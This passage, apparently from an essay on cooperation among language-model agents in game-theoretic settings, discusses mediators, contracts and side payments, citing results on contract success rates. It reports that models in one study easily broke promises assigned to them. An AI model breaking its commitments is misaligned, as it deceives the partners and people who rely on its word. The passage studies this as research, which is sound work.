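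Repetition and reputation can work if the agents take turns in the worst place or if future partners reward the loser, but then the loss isn't permanent. If the first agent always bears the loss, it gives up 2 points every round, and it can secure 4 whatever the others threaten. A mediator that would choose plan B also fails, because the first agent does better by not delegating. Tewolde and colleagues prove that their mechanisms can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, but plan B isn't such an outcome.

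Contracts can do more, as an example from the same paper shows. Player 1 can choose a safe option that gives it 1 point and player 2 nothing, or another option that gives player 2 up to 10 points and player 1 nothing. Without a contract, player 1 takes the safe option, and the pair gets 1 point in total. If player 2 commits to giving player 1 five points for choosing the other option, both can end up with 5.

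The same remedy is available in principle whenever an individual's payoff conflicts with the total. If one plan has a higher total than another, those who gain from it gain more than the others lose, so they can cover the loss, as the two winners could under plan B.

Compensating agents for a loss is therefore usually simpler than making them willing to bear it, provided that points can move between agents and something enforces the payment. A promise to pay wouldn't be enough, because models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* easily broke the promises assigned to them. Agents may also struggle to write a suitable contract when their positions differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the contracts that models proposed would have made cooperation a safe choice. In the trust game, where the two players have different roles, every model except Claude succeeded only 50–67% of the time.

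A group can't compensate an agent after a law removes it from the lake or its test run ends. The group could compensate the agent in advance, but only if the agent valued something it could receive before leaving. Otherwise, the group has to rely on the agent's willingness to bear the loss. Rehm's note in praise of sacrifice shows that a prompt can produce this willingness, at least in a simulated vote. A record of other agents' generosity might also produce it, but the agents that responded to such a record gave up at most ten points.
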